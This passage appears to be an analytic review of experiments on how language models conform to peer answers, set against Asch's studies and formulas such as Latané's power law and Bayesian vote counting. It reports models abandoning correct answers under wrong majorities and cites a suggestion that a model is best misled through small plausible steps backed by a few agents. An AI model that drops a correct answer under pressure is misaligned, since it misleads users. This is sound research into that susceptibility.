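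With ten peers, the average shift ranges from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. This isn't a fair ranking, because each model's questions depend on the words it wrote, and a model that nearly always writes the same word produces few questions. Gemini 4 Argon had only two, with shifts of 0 and 85 points, so its average of 43 represents neither. The near words allow a better comparison, since every model answered ten questions that set one against its favourite. On these questions, Gemini 4 Argon had the smallest average shift, at 10 points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the largest, at 63, although both are Google models.

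### Plausible and implausible answers

With ten peers, a word close in meaning to the favourite gained 30 points on average, a somewhat similar word gained 24, and a distant word gained nothing. In Anna's case, each model chose "unease" over "dread" in at most 8 per cent of trials when alone. After ten peers chose "unease", the models did so in 30 to 100 per cent of trials. When ten peers chose "excitement", no model followed them in any of 100 trials.

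A single peer who names one of the model's own words has about as much influence (22 points) as ten peers who name a somewhat similar word (24 points). Ten peers who name an unsuitable word have no influence that the experiment could detect. In this sense, the plausibility of the word matters more than the number of peers. Adding peers has the largest proportional effect for somewhat similar words. From one peer to ten, the shift toward these words grows from 5 points to 24, while the shift toward the model's own words roughly doubles.

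This pattern makes sense if the peers' answers work like evidence, because a little evidence can settle a close decision but a lopsided one takes far more. Another set of questions, which paired a near word with a somewhat similar one and left out the favourite, supports this reading. The model had written neither word on its own, yet ten peers shifted its choice by 43 points, compared with 30 when the near word competed with the favourite. So peers can move the model towards a word it would not have produced itself, provided the alternative is weak.

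The peers may have had some influence even when the measured shift is zero. If ten peers made "excitement" a thousand times more likely, raising its probability from one in ten million to one in ten thousand, a hundred samples would almost never reveal the change. The result shows that ten peers are too few to make the models choose such a word, but it leaves open what fifty would do.

It would also be misleading to compare the 49-point shift with Asch's result, in which subjects gave wrong answers on 37 per cent of critical trials. Anna could well feel unease, so a model that switches to that word has not made a mistake. Only the far words are wrong in the way that Asch's lines were, and the frontier models almost never chose them. The closest to an exception is a sentence about a gallery that was almost ____ on a Saturday although entry was free. GPT-6 Sol never chose "full" over "sparse"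 when alone, but did so in 15 per cent of trials with five peers. "Sparse" is itself an awkward fit, so the alternative to the peers' word was again weak.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou describe shifts toward the model's own words as closer to informational influence and shifts toward words it never wrote as closer to normative influence, though they do not claim the model experiences social pressure. The labels still seem doubtful, because a peer who suggests a good synonym also provides information.

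They also conclude that someone who wanted to mislead a model would do better to lead it through several small, plausible steps, each backed by a few agents, than to confront it with a large group that gives a far-fetched answer. The experiment tested only single steps in separate chats, so it cannot show whether the effects of several steps would accumulate.

### Models that keep yielding

Other models give in to answers that are plainly wrong. Bellina and colleagues tested twelve open models on pictures with two options, using only pictures for which the model was certain of the right option when it answered alone. For most of the models, the probability of choosing the wrong option kept rising as the number of wrong peers grew to ten, and for some it came close to 1. For a few of the larger models, it levelled off at three or four peers, much as it does for people.

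Confusion could explain any curve that levels off near 50 per cent, but it cannot explain the curves that approach 100 per cent. The general rise is unlikely to be due to chance, since Bellina and colleagues used 100 pictures for each model and task and repeated the test 64 times at each group size, drawing the peers' sentences at random.

The shape of the curve may depend more on the model than on the type of picture. For Qwen2.5 32B, one of the larger models, the curves for lines, colours and dots are almost the same. But the difficulty of individual pictures matters a great deal. Peers have more influence when their answer is almost right, as with near and far words.

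Bellina and colleagues' results do not establish that larger models level off earlier. They report in the abstract that larger models conform less on simple tasks, but in the discussion they describe small and large models as comparable. They also tested only twelve models from four families, which is too few to separate the effect of size from differences between the companies that trained them.

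### Knowledge questions

In earlier experiments with text questions, yielding also rose with the number of wrong peers. Zhu and colleagues count the subject model as a participant, so their groups of two to ten contain one to nine wrong peers. They tested the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B on six datasets: general knowledge, common sense, trivia, counting objects and two sets of political opinions. On all six, the model gave the peers' answer more often and kept its own less often as the group grew.

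Zhu and colleagues found no trivia question that the model continued to answer correctly at every group size. For a separate analysis of confidence, they therefore used questions that it still answered correctly with up to seven peers. Some of the model's new errors differed from the peers' wrong answer, so not all of them count as yielding.

Among the small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B yielded less than Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, reduced conformity in all four model families. Testing a model before this training would therefore overstate conformity in the version people use.

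Changes on a single question are hard to interpret in this study, because Zhu and colleagues redrew the peers' wrong answer at each group size. If the model followed three peers who chose C but resisted seven who chose D, the reason may be that D was less plausible. Such differences should average out over a whole dataset, so they are no reason to doubt the overall rise.

The control with random answers suggests that this rise comes from agreement among the peers rather than from the length of the dialogue. However, the paper leaves unclear whether some of the random answers were correct. If they were, the peers who gave them would have supported the model's own answer and hidden some of the damage.

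Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested many more models at fewer group sizes. They compared one wrong peer with four on 23 open models of 14 to 70 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2026. Each question has one fixed wrong answer, so the plausibility of the peers' answer does not change with their number. The average conformity rates, in per cent, were:

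| Dataset | Type of question | 1 wrong peer | 4 wrong peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge, multiple choice | 11.2 | 22.8 |
| GPQA | Difficult science, multiple choice | 36.5 | 54.8 |
| SimpleQA | Factual recall, no options | 42.5 | 71.0 |

In the models, one wrong peer has about half the effect of four on MMLU and more than half on the other two datasets. In Asch's experiments, by contrast, a single opponent had almost no effect.

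Lucky guesses are part of the reason, since a model that guessed correctly has no basis for rejecting a peer's wrong answer. Hussain and Nielbo estimate that guesses make up about 12 per cent of the correct answers on MMLU and as much as 57 per cent on GPQA. To reduce the effect of guessing, they looked separately at correct answers that the model had kept when faced with one wrong peer. Four peers still overturned 14.7 per cent of these on MMLU and 34.4 per cent on GPQA. Additional peers can therefore overturn answers that the model had some basis for, although keeping an answer against one peer is only indirect evidence of knowledge.

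Of the MMLU answers that the model abandoned when one peer gave a wrong answer, only 73.4 per cent went to the peers' option when four peers chose it. So a model that yields to one peer does not always yield to a larger group, even when the wrong answer is the same. The average rate of yielding rises smoothly as peers are added, but the model starts yielding on some questions and stops on others, as GPT-6 Sol does.

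Adding peers affected conformity more than making them more emphatic. With four peers, conformity on MMLU was 22.8 per cent when they gave plain answers, 18.6 per cent when they expressed great certainty, and 24.9 per cent when they gave a one-line reason. Zhu and colleagues found that confident peers increased conformity, but they compared them with peers who spoke in a neutral conversational tone. The confident replies were also worded differently, so the two results may not conflict.

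Conformity varies far more between models than between one peer and four. With four peers, it ranged from 1.8 to 83.7 per cent across models on MMLU. The number of parameters a model uses for each word did not predict its conformity, but more accurate models tended to conform less, with a correlation of −0.64. A model's resistance may also depend on the task. Yi-1.5-34B-Chat conformed least on both multiple-choice datasets but gave up 63 per cent of its correct answers on SimpleQA.

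### Why the curves differ

Differences in how the studies measure yielding explain some of the disagreement. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou average changes in probability, often for words that the model already chose some of the time. One peer can raise the probability of such a word a lot, which leaves less room for more peers to raise it further. In studies that keep only correctly answered questions, the wrong answer starts at zero and can rise through the whole range. But this cannot be the main reason for the frontier models' plateau, since they also stopped shifting on most questions where the probability still had plenty of room to rise.

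Question difficulty affects the height of the curve more clearly than its shape. Hussain and Nielbo averaged the results of their 23 models on each of MMLU's 57 subjects and found a correlation of −0.92 between accuracy and conformity, stronger than the one Zhu and colleagues found for Llama 3 8B. On SimpleQA, the models gave up 77.5 per cent of their correct answers when these were numbers and 59.8 per cent when they were people's names. Hussain and Nielbo think that models yield most when they cannot check an answer. That would fit the contrast with the missing-word questions, where the rest of the sentence shows that "excitement" does not belong.

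The number of answer options also affects conformity. With two options, a model that abandons its answer has to adopt the peers' answer. With four options or none, it can switch to a different wrong answer instead, which lowers the conformity rate. But in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment on SimpleQA, which lists no options, models exactly copied the peers' answer in 87.9 per cent of the cases where they abandoned their own. One reason may be that the peers' answer was the only candidate in the prompt.

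A model's apparent tendency to conform can also reverse when the task changes. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, had models vote in a meeting of 20 people on whether to display apples or bananas in a room. The prompt gave the model a private preference and said that everyone it had consulted preferred the other fruit. When the model had consulted four people and the ballot showed each voter's name, Llama 3.1 70B voted with them every time, while Llama 3.1 8B showed little tendency to conform. Llama 3 8B, the smaller model's close predecessor, was among the models that conformed more readily on Zhu and colleagues' knowledge questions. The fruit vote has no correct answer, and stating the model's preference in the prompt may make that preference easier to keep. The four people consulted were also only a fifth of the meeting, so they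 were unanimous but not a majority.

The age of the models is the hardest factor to assess. The small models of 2024 continue to yield as the group grows, while the frontier models of 2026 stop shifting early and resist implausible answers. Better training could explain this difference, which is consistent with the link between accuracy and resistance in Hussain and Nielbo's data. But Rajasekaran and Vasileiou used different models and questions from the other studies, so their flat curves may be due as much to the choice between synonyms as to the newer models.

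## What a rule that only counts answers would predict

Psychologists have proposed formulas that predict an exact level of conformity for each majority size. Another formula follows from probability theory if we assume that a subject treats every answer as a separate piece of evidence. It also predicts how much a single ally should affect conformity, but people's behavior differs greatly from that prediction.

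### Formulas for the human curve

Bibb Latané's social impact theory treats other people as forces acting on an individual. Their combined effect depends on their strength (status or ability, for example), their closeness in space or time, and their number. Latané and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, applied the theory to conformity. When only the number of people *N* varies, the law is

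- impact = *s* × *N*ᵗ

where *s* is the impact of one person and the exponent *t* is less than 1. Each additional person therefore has less effect than the one before. With an exponent of 0.5, four people have twice the impact of one, and it takes sixteen to double it again.

Latané and Wolf fitted this law to two sets of human data. For the line judgments of Gerard, Wilhelmy and Conolley, the best curve started at 14 per cent conformity with one opponent and had an exponent of about 0.5. It fitted the averages better than a straight line, but any fit is doubtful because the study confounded sex with majority size. The other data came from Latané and Davis, who asked students to sign under "Yes" or "No" on questions about local newspapers. Most pages already had between one and twelve signatures, all in the same column. For these data, the curve started at 24 per cent and had an exponent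 of 0.38.

The law predicts that the first opponent should have the largest effect, but in Asch's data the first opponent had almost none. Latané and Wolf suggest that the students Asch tested trusted their eyes so much that the first two opponents only brought them to the point where they might yield.

In 1984, Tanford and Penrod proposed an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, then rises steeply and levels off at a ceiling *c*:

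- impact = *c* × exp(−4 × exp(−*N*¹·¹⁷⁵))

The published exponent is 1.75, but Bond suspects a misprint because 1.175 reproduces the original results better. Two opponents would produce 87 per cent of the maximum effect with an exponent of 1.75, but 66 per cent with 1.175.

Two other formulas use the majority's share of the whole group, *N* ÷ (*N* + 1). Mullen took conformity to be proportional to this share. He reasoned that a lone person stands out more against a larger majority, becomes more self-conscious and so tries harder to match the norm. Stasser and Davis squared the share for public answers because they assumed that it affects both steps of conforming, taking in the group's message and then yielding to it.

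Bond scaled all four formulas to give similar values for three opponents. His constants imply the following conformity rates, in per cent:

| | 1 opponent | 3 opponents | 10 opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latané | 20 | 33 | 58 |
| Tanford and Penrod | 8 | 30 | 33 |
| Mullen | 22 | 33 | 40 |
| Stasser and Davis, public answers | 15 | 33 | 49 |
| Asch's 1955 data | 4 | 32 | 35 (nine opponents) |

The formulas differ most at ten opponents, where there is hardly any human evidence. Apart from Asch's largest groups, none of the 125 experiments Bond analysed had more than nine opponents.

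Within the range psychologists have studied, the data do not favour any of the formulas. When Bond left out the experiments with a single opponent, neither Latané's law, Mullen's ratio nor the S-shaped curve fitted significantly better than a straight line. The straight line also fitted poorly. For public answers given face to face, it explained 9 per cent of the variation between experiments, compared with 8 per cent for Latané's law and 2 per cent for the S-shaped curve. Earlier reviews had favoured curves partly because they included groups with no opponents or only one, where the effects are small and a straight line fits poorly.

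The upward slope in Asch's own set-up also depends heavily on the smallest and largest majorities. Bond found similar average effects for three to seven opponents, but a small effect in the one experiment with two and somewhat larger effects in those with eight. Asch's plateau may therefore be roughly right between three and seven.

### The power law and the frontier models

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou measured average shifts toward another of the model's own words of 22, 38, 47 and 49 points with one, two, five and ten peers. These shifts do not follow a power law. A power law through the first and last figures has an exponent of 0.35 and predicts 28 points with two peers and 39 with five, so the measured curve rises faster at the start and flattens sooner.

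A power law has a constant exponent, but the exponent that fits these figures falls as peers are added, from about 0.8 between one and two peers to 0.2 between two and five and 0.07 between five and ten. If it stayed at about 0.8, ten peers would shift the answers by more than 100 points, which is impossible.

Mullen's ratio fits the results better. Scaled to give 49 points with ten peers, it predicts 27, 36 and 45 for the smaller groups. That is close for a formula with one adjustable number, but the fit is to four averages, and the individual questions have very different curves.

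Bellina and colleagues describe the conformity of their open models as "aligned with Social Impact Theory". Their results support the theory loosely, since the number of peers and the peers' supposed authority both mattered. The results do not support the power law as a general rule. The law predicts that impact keeps growing as peers are added, but a few of the larger models stopped responding to additional peers after three or four.

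### Each answer as a piece of evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities, can be used to work out how much a subject *should* yield, which none of these formulas provides. Suppose a subject model is choosing between a right and a wrong option. The rule multiplies the odds for the wrong option (its probability divided by that of the right one) by a likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence. When a peer names the wrong option, the ratio is the probability of that answer if the option were correct divided by its probability if the option were incorrect. On a yes/no question, the ratio is 2 for a peer who is right two times out of three and 9 for one who is right nine times out of ten.

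If the peers are independent and equally reliable, each wrong vote multiplies the odds by the ratio *L* and each correct vote divides them by it. In logarithms, this becomes

- log-odds after the peers = private log-odds + (wrong votes − correct votes) × log *L*

where the private log-odds describe the model's view when it answers alone.

In an invented example, a model is 99 per cent sure of the right answer and its peers have a ratio of 2. The odds for the wrong option start at 1 to 99. Seven wrong peers each double the odds, raising them to 128 to 99, a probability of 56 per cent. The model should yield much sooner to more reliable peers. Three peers with a ratio of 9 would raise the probability to 88 per cent, so yielding to a small group is not irrational in itself.

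A rule that only counts answers gives an S-shaped curve if the model starts out confident, and something like Latané's curve if it starts out unsure. In the example with a ratio of 2, where the model starts out confident, the probability of the wrong answer is 2 per cent after one peer, 7 after three and 91 after ten. The first peer adds only one percentage point and the seventh adds 17. If the model had been undecided between the two options, the first peer would have added 17 points, the second 13 and the third 9.

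Campbell and Fairey found a similar reversal in people who estimated numbers of dots. According to Bond, the first opponent mattered most when people had little opportunity to see the dots and the wrong estimate was close to the truth. When people could see the dots well and the estimate was far off, adding two more opponents had more effect than the first. Campbell and Fairey connected the S-shaped curve with normative influence, because people are used to disagreeing with one person but find it uncomfortable to disagree with several. But a rule that only counts answers as evidence produces the same reversal without any discomfort.

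If a model only counted answers, each further peer would multiply the odds of the peers' answer by the same factor, however many had already spoken. The curve for a single question would then not level off until the model was nearly certain of that answer. On one question from Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, Claude Opus 5.5 chose "apprehension" over "dread" in 5 per cent of trials with no peers, and in 26, 49, 74 and 78 per cent with one, two, five and ten peers. The first peer multiplied the odds by 6.7, the second by 2.7, the next three together by 3, and the last five together by only 1.2.

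The same slowdown appears on most questions where the odds can be measured. Of the 36 questions that set two of the model's own words against each other, 16 allow a comparison. On these, the first two peers raised the share of their word, and none of the shares needed to calculate the log-odds was 0 or 100 per cent. If a model only counted answers, the last five peers would add two and a half times as much to the log-odds as the first two. On 15 of the 16 questions they added less than the first two did, and on several they lowered the log-odds. With 100 samples per condition, results for single questions are noisy, but noise would not push nearly all of them in the same direction. The comparison leaves out every question of this kind for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model that yielded most.

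One of those excluded questions, "ruthless" against "wanton", fits pure counting well. If each peer multiplied the odds by about 1.65, this would explain the steep rise between five and ten peers. The model would then choose "ruthless" about once in a hundred trials with two peers and less often with fewer, so it is unsurprising that it never did in those conditions. A power law cannot produce such a late rise.

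### One ally or two missing opponents

Under pure counting, only the difference between wrong and correct votes matters. Turning one of seven wrong peers into an ally leaves six votes against one, a difference of five. Removing two of the seven also leaves a difference of five. The two changes should therefore have the same effect.

A wrong dissenter should matter less. If peers who make mistakes are equally likely to choose any of the wrong options, a vote for a third option is no evidence about which of the other two is right. Replacing one member of the majority with a wrong dissenter should then have almost the same effect as removing that member. For the model in the example, the predictions are:

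| Seven peers, or fewer | Wrong votes minus correct votes | Probability of the majority's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 wrong | 7 | 56% |
| 6 wrong, 1 wrong dissenter | 6 | about 39% |
| 6 wrong, 1 ally | 5 | 24% |
| 5 wrong, nobody else | 5 | 24% |
| 5 wrong, 2 allies | 3 | 7% |

Even here, one ally cuts the probability by more than half, so a large drop after someone dissents does not by itself show that unanimity has a special effect. A more useful test compares the group containing a dissenter with a smaller unanimous group. Under a rule that only counts answers, the two conditions should match on every question, whatever the model's confidence or the peers' reliability, so researchers don't need to estimate either. The conditions should also match on average, whether researchers measure probabilities or count changed answers.

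People clearly do not just count answers. In Asch's experiments, the error rate barely changed between four and seven opponents, so a pure counting rule predicts that one ally should make little difference. Yet a truthful partner cut errors from 32 to 5.5 per cent, which is between the rates he found with one opponent and with two. The dissenter who gave the most extreme wrong answers also reduced errors far more than removing one opponent would.

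Latané's theory comes closer, because it subtracts the smaller side's impact from the larger side's. With an exponent of 0.5, seven opponents have √7, or 2.65, times the impact of one person. Six opponents and one ally have a net impact of √6 − 1, or 1.45, about the same as two unanimous opponents. The ally lowers the net impact mainly because the first person on a side adds much more to its impact than the seventh does.

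Davis and Latané tested the subtraction with written descriptions of strangers. Each participant read up to 12 positive and 12 negative adjectives, each supposedly from a different acquaintance of the stranger, and rated how much they would like the stranger. Participants rated the strangers as if they had subtracted the weaker influence from the stronger. When the adjectives were all positive or all negative, their influence grew roughly as the square root of their number. This experiment resembles a prompt more than Asch's classroom does, because participants only read what absent people had said.

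The subtraction still underestimates the effect of Asch's partner, predicting a fall of 45 per cent instead of 83. Latané and Wolf report the partner result as a fall from 33 to 13 per cent, which is closer to their prediction but smaller than the fall in Asch's 1951 chapter.

Both rules predict that the two sides of an evenly divided group cancel out, so results from such a group can't distinguish between them. Bellina and colleagues found roughly this cancellation in one of their models.

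### Peers who are not independent

The counting rule assumes that each peer reached an answer separately. Suppose instead that the peers are seven copies of one language model, all running the same prompt with greedy decoding. Their identical answers contain no more information than one answer. A subject who knew this would give the seven copies the same weight as a single peer, so conformity would not rise with the number of copies. One independent ally as reliable as the copied model would cancel out all seven. Both the flat curve and the powerful ally, which look irrational in people, would therefore be rational in this case.

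Usually the subject can only suspect copying. Let *r* be the chance that a peer is right and *q* the chance that all the peers repeat a single source. On a yes/no question, the likelihood ratio for *N* unanimous peers is

- [*q* × *r* + (1 − *q*) × *r*ᴺ] ÷ [*q* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *r*)ᴺ]

As another invented example, suppose each peer is right nine times out of ten and there is a one in ten chance that the peers are copying one another. A subject who was 99 per cent sure of the right answer should give the peers' wrong answer a probability of 8 per cent with one peer, 30 with two, 41 with three, 39 with five and 29 with ten. The probability peaks at three peers and then declines because longer runs of agreement are stronger evidence of copying. Ten independent peers would all be right only about a third of the time, while peers who copy always agree.

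The resemblance to Asch's curve is partly luck, since other values of *r* and *q* move the peak. But the example shows that yielding less to ten peers than to five, as GPT-6 Sol did, could be a reasonable response to repeated answers. Copying can explain an ally's strong effect only if the subject sees the majority as one bloc and the ally as an outsider. If the subject suspects only that *everyone* copied, a single dissenter disproves this, and the six who still agree become more convincing.

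People seem to give less weight to opinions from people they see as a group. Bond cites a 1977 experiment by Wilder in which people had less influence when the experimenter called them a "discussion group" than when the same number appeared as unconnected individuals, even though they had formed their opinions before any discussion. In their prompt, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou called the peers "other participants" and did not tell the frontier models whether those peers had answered separately, so the flat part of the curve may reflect a discount for repetition or a limit on how far repeated answers can move a model.

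## What happens when one or more peers dissent

In Asch's experiments, one peer who answered correctly cut participants' errors from 32 to 5.5 per cent, but a correct peer has no such effect on the average language model. Larger models conform slightly less when one peer gives the correct answer, but several smaller ones conform more. Small models mostly keep giving the wrong answer until the correct and wrong votes are nearly equal in number. The effects of other kinds of dissent are harder to compare because the experiments often changed several things at once.

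### One correct ally

Soffer and colleagues ran a close copy of Asch's partner experiment. The baseline is their usual group of seven peers who all give the same wrong answer. In the ally condition, the fourth peer, who answers in the same position as Asch's partner, gives the correct letter. The prompt has no group labels, so the only information it gives about the peers is their answers.

The twelve subjects are Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model faced 100 trials per task and condition. One of the nine tasks copies Asch's line judgments, with the lines drawn as rows of equals signs. Five use exam questions: school science at two levels of difficulty, science and maths from MMLU at high-school and college level, and MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with up to ten options per question. The other three are logic puzzles about the order of three, five or seven objects.

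When seven peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, the average conformity rate was 13.3 per cent. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, reached 40.8 per cent, but no other model exceeded 16.9 per cent. On the line task, five of the twelve models, all 8B or smaller, conformed more often than Asch's subjects did. This comparison means little, because small models do the task poorly even without peers, while Asch's subjects could see the lines clearly.

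One ally left the average conformity rate almost unchanged, at 14.1 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 1.4 percentage points to a rise of 3.0. An ally as effective as Asch's partner would have cut the rate by 11 points, to about 2 per cent, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between the models and people.

The average combines increases and decreases. Five of the twelve models, all between 3B and 14B parameters, yielded more with an ally than without one. Qwen2.5 7B had the largest increase, 9.6 points, and accounts for almost all of the rise in the average because the changes in the other eleven models nearly cancel out. All four models with 27B or more parameters yielded less with an ally, but only by 0.6 to 3.5 points.

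Soffer and colleagues conclude that an ally helps the models that were already resisting. They point out that larger models conformed significantly less than smaller ones when an ally was present (a correlation of −0.68), but that the correlation was not significant when the peers were unanimous (−0.47). With only twelve models, the difference between these correlations could easily be chance. Conformity fell in all four large models when an ally was present, which is better evidence, but this would still happen one time in sixteen if each model's conformity were equally likely to rise or fall.

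Some evidence suggests that the increases are not limited to this experiment. In *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (2025), which introduced the CogMir test framework, Liu and colleagues also put a single correct ally among the peers. According to Soffer and colleagues, the ally increased conformity on multiple-choice questions in most of the models tested. Their summary gives no figures, so the size of the increases is unclear.

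If each vote counts in favour of the option it names, a rule that only counts answers cannot produce an increase in conformity when one of seven peers dissents. There are two possible explanations, both guesses. The dissenter may make the other six answers more convincing by showing that the peers did not copy each other, though a 7B model seems unlikely to work this out before it outputs a single letter. Alternatively, seven identical letters may look like an oddity of the prompt, while a list with one exception looks more like answers from real participants.

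### From one ally to five

Soffer and colleagues then replaced more of the wrong peers with allies, on eight of the nine tasks. The table gives average conformity rates in per cent:

| Correct allies among seven peers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong votes minus correct votes | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Two models of up to 4B | 27.8 | 29.2 | 25.2 | 15.2 | 3.5 |
| Six models of 7B to 14B | 10.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
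| Four models of 27B and above | 7.1 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

With five allies, the large models' rate was 0.2 per cent.

Conformity in the small and medium models barely changes until the third ally, then falls sharply. Soffer and colleagues describe this as a majority-count rule, in which a model abandons the wrong answer once the correct one has more votes. In the large models, each additional ally lowers conformity.

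The lead of wrong votes over correct ones can explain most of both patterns. The model answers every question in the experiment correctly when alone, so it starts out favouring the correct answer at least slightly. A lead of one wrong vote can overturn only the answers that the model barely preferred, while a lead of seven can also overturn firmer ones. Once correct votes are in the lead, nothing favours the wrong answer, so conformity should be zero, and the observed rates with four allies are close to that.

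On this reading, the table also shows how firmly the models held their answers. In the two smallest models, a lead of one vote produces a rate of 15.2 per cent, more than half the rate under a unanimous group. Many of the answers these models gave up must therefore have been very weakly held, which fits the earlier suspicion that small models pass the solo test partly by lucky guesses. In the large models, a lead of one vote produces less than a fifth of the unanimous rate. These models gave up fewer answers, and most of those changed only under a larger majority.

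The increase in conformity with one ally is the main exception to the counting pattern. Among the medium models, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B account for most of the increase, and the other four changed little on average.

Breaking unanimity does not seem to have a special effect in the large models. In Asch's experiments, the first ally removed most of the conformity, but in these models the first ally lowers the conformity rate by 1.1 points, the second by 1.7 and the third by 3.0. A stricter test would use a unanimous group of five for comparison, but Soffer and colleagues always used seven peers.

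### Allies and written reasoning

In chain-of-thought mode, the same experiment gives a lower average conformity rate with unanimous peers, 6.7 per cent. Adding one ally lowers it to 6.0 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. The ally raises no model's rate by more than 1.2 points, so the large increase in Qwen2.5 7B appears only when the model answers immediately.

When the smallest models reason before answering, their conformity also declines gradually as allies are added. With zero to five allies, they give the wrong peers' answer 14.3, 14.7, 13.7, 11.5, 9.9 and 5.5 per cent of the time. Soffer and colleagues consider this closer to updating on evidence than the sudden drop in answer-only mode. That seems doubtful, because someone who updates on votes should almost never choose an answer with fewer votes. With four allies, these models choose the wrong peers' answer more often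 when they reason first (9.9 per cent) than when they do not (3.5 per cent).

A more likely explanation is that small models make reasoning mistakes, some of which happen to lead to the option the incorrect peers chose. These cases count as conformity even if the peers had no influence. Their conformity rate in chain-of-thought mode may therefore include errors that more allies cannot remove.

The large models come closest to the human pattern when they reason. One ally more than halves their conformity rate, from 2.6 to 1.2 per cent, and four more allies only bring it down to 0.8. But the first ally's effect amounts to only about 45 answers in 3,200 trials (four models, eight tasks per model and 100 trials per task).

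### Mixed answers about pictures

Bellina and colleagues found an apparently much stronger effect of dissent. They showed the 32B vision version of Qwen2.5 pictures in which one of two coloured squares matches a reference. When 20 per cent of the peers' answers were correct, the model's probability of choosing the wrong option was markedly lower than with unanimous groups of the same size. When half were correct, the peers had almost no influence.

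The results don't establish this, because a model that only counts votes would produce them too. If two of ten peers give the correct answer, the wrong option's lead shrinks from ten votes to six. The invented model from the previous section doubles an option's odds with each vote for it and has no special reaction to dissent. Ten wrong peers raise its probability of choosing the wrong option to 91 per cent, but eight wrong peers and two correct ones raise it only to 39 per cent. With five on each side, the votes cancel and the probability returns to 1 per cent.

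Showing that unanimity itself matters would require the wrong option to be less probable with eight wrong peers and two allies than with six peers who are all wrong. Bellina and colleagues varied both the number of peers and the share of correct answers in the same model, so their data should allow this comparison, but their argument relies on comparing groups of equal size.

The contrast with Soffer and colleagues is also smaller than it appears. Two allies among seven peers lowered conformity in their large models by 39 per cent, and three lowered it by 82 per cent. If Bellina and colleagues had tested only one ally among seven or more peers, they might have found a modest effect too. They also measured probabilities, which are more sensitive than final answers.

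### A dissenter who is also wrong

An ally breaks the majority's unanimity and also supplies the correct answer. To separate these two effects, Zhu and colleagues added one extra peer who gave a wrong answer different from the majority's. They call this peer the devil's advocate, after the psychologist Irving Janis's advice that groups assign someone to argue against the prevailing view.

On MMLU questions, the devil's advocate clearly reduced conformity in Llama 3 and Gemma 2, the two model families that had conformed most. It had less effect in Mistral and Qwen2. The models also kept their own correct answer more often, so the drop in conformity did not come only from switching to a different wrong answer.

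Dissent reduced the models' conformity as much on opinion questions as on factual ones. In people, Allen and Levine found in 1969 that additional dissent reduced conformity on factual questions but had less effect on opinions. One reason may be that people treat a lone dissenter's opinion as a matter of taste, which would tell them little about whether the majority is right.

An extra vote for a third option reduced conformity, although under pure counting it should not affect the choice between the correct answer and the majority's. This is the clearest departure from pure counting in the experiments on dissent.

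The result can still make sense as a response to evidence if the subject does not know how reliable the peers are. Suppose a question has four options, and the peers are equally likely to be all competent, each right nine times out of ten, or all guessing at random. The subject at first gives its own answer a probability of 99 per cent and the majority's answer 1 per cent. Six unanimous peers raise the majority's answer to 96 per cent. A seventh peer who chooses a different wrong option lowers it to 75 per cent, because disagreement is more common among peers who are guessing. An ally would lower it by almost exactly the same amount, because in this example the drop depends mostly on whether somebody disagreed.

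Dissent might also reduce conformity by interrupting the repetition of the majority's answer, even if the model makes no judgment about the peers. Zhu and colleagues think their models pay too much attention to the repeated answer, which would also explain why a one-sentence summary produced less conformity than a list. If dissent reduces conformity only by interrupting the repetition, an unrelated line of text in the same place might reduce it too.

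### BenchForm: dissenters with a history

Weng, Chen and Wang's *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* introduced BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 reasoning and language questions in 13 tasks. Six scripted peers with names such as Mary and John answer in sentences before the subject model does. In some versions, the peers answer only once. In two others, called Trust and Doubt, the prompt first shows five earlier rounds of questions with everyone's answers.

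In Trust, the peers are right in the earlier rounds and wrong in the final one. Doubt reverses this order. BenchForm's conformity rate is the share of questions the model solved alone that it gets wrong after seeing the peers' answers. In Trust, this roughly measures how often the model yields to a wrong majority, but in Doubt it measures how often the model rejects the correct answer that all six peers gave.

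Under Doubt, when all six peers gave the correct answer, Llama 3 70B contradicted them and got 69.9 per cent of its solved questions wrong. That figure fell to 32.6 per cent when the "majority size" was three. Because the unanimous peers were right, the fall does not show that the model yields less to a wrong majority as the majority shrinks.

To reduce the majority size, Weng and colleagues reversed the behaviour of some peers in every round. This is how the two groups answer:

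| Version | Majority, earlier rounds | Majority, final round | Dissenters, earlier rounds | Dissenters, final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| Doubt | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Wrong |

When the majority size in Doubt falls from six to three, three peers give a wrong answer in the final round instead of the correct one. Llama 3 70B made fewer mistakes after this change, although a model that only counted the current votes should make more.

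Weighting each peer by past accuracy does not explain this either. In the divided condition, the three peers who have always been right support the wrong answer, and the three who have always been wrong support the correct one, so relying on individual records would favor the wrong answer.

The subject model's own lines in the history may better explain the fall from 69.9 to 32.6 per cent. The prompt includes five earlier answers under the name "You", all scripted and correct. In the unanimous version of Doubt, "You" contradicts all six peers five times in a row. A language model that continues this pattern will contradict them again in the final round, when they are right. With a 3–3 split, "You" agrees with half the group each time, so the pattern disappears. If so, the fall has little to do with social pressure.

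In the Trust condition, where the majority's final answer is wrong, Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 405B both made more mistakes with one dissenter than with none. Qwen's error rate rose from about 30 to 39.9 per cent, and Llama's rose from 15.3 to 29.7 per cent. Weng and colleagues suggest that a single dissenting opinion may make conformity worse.

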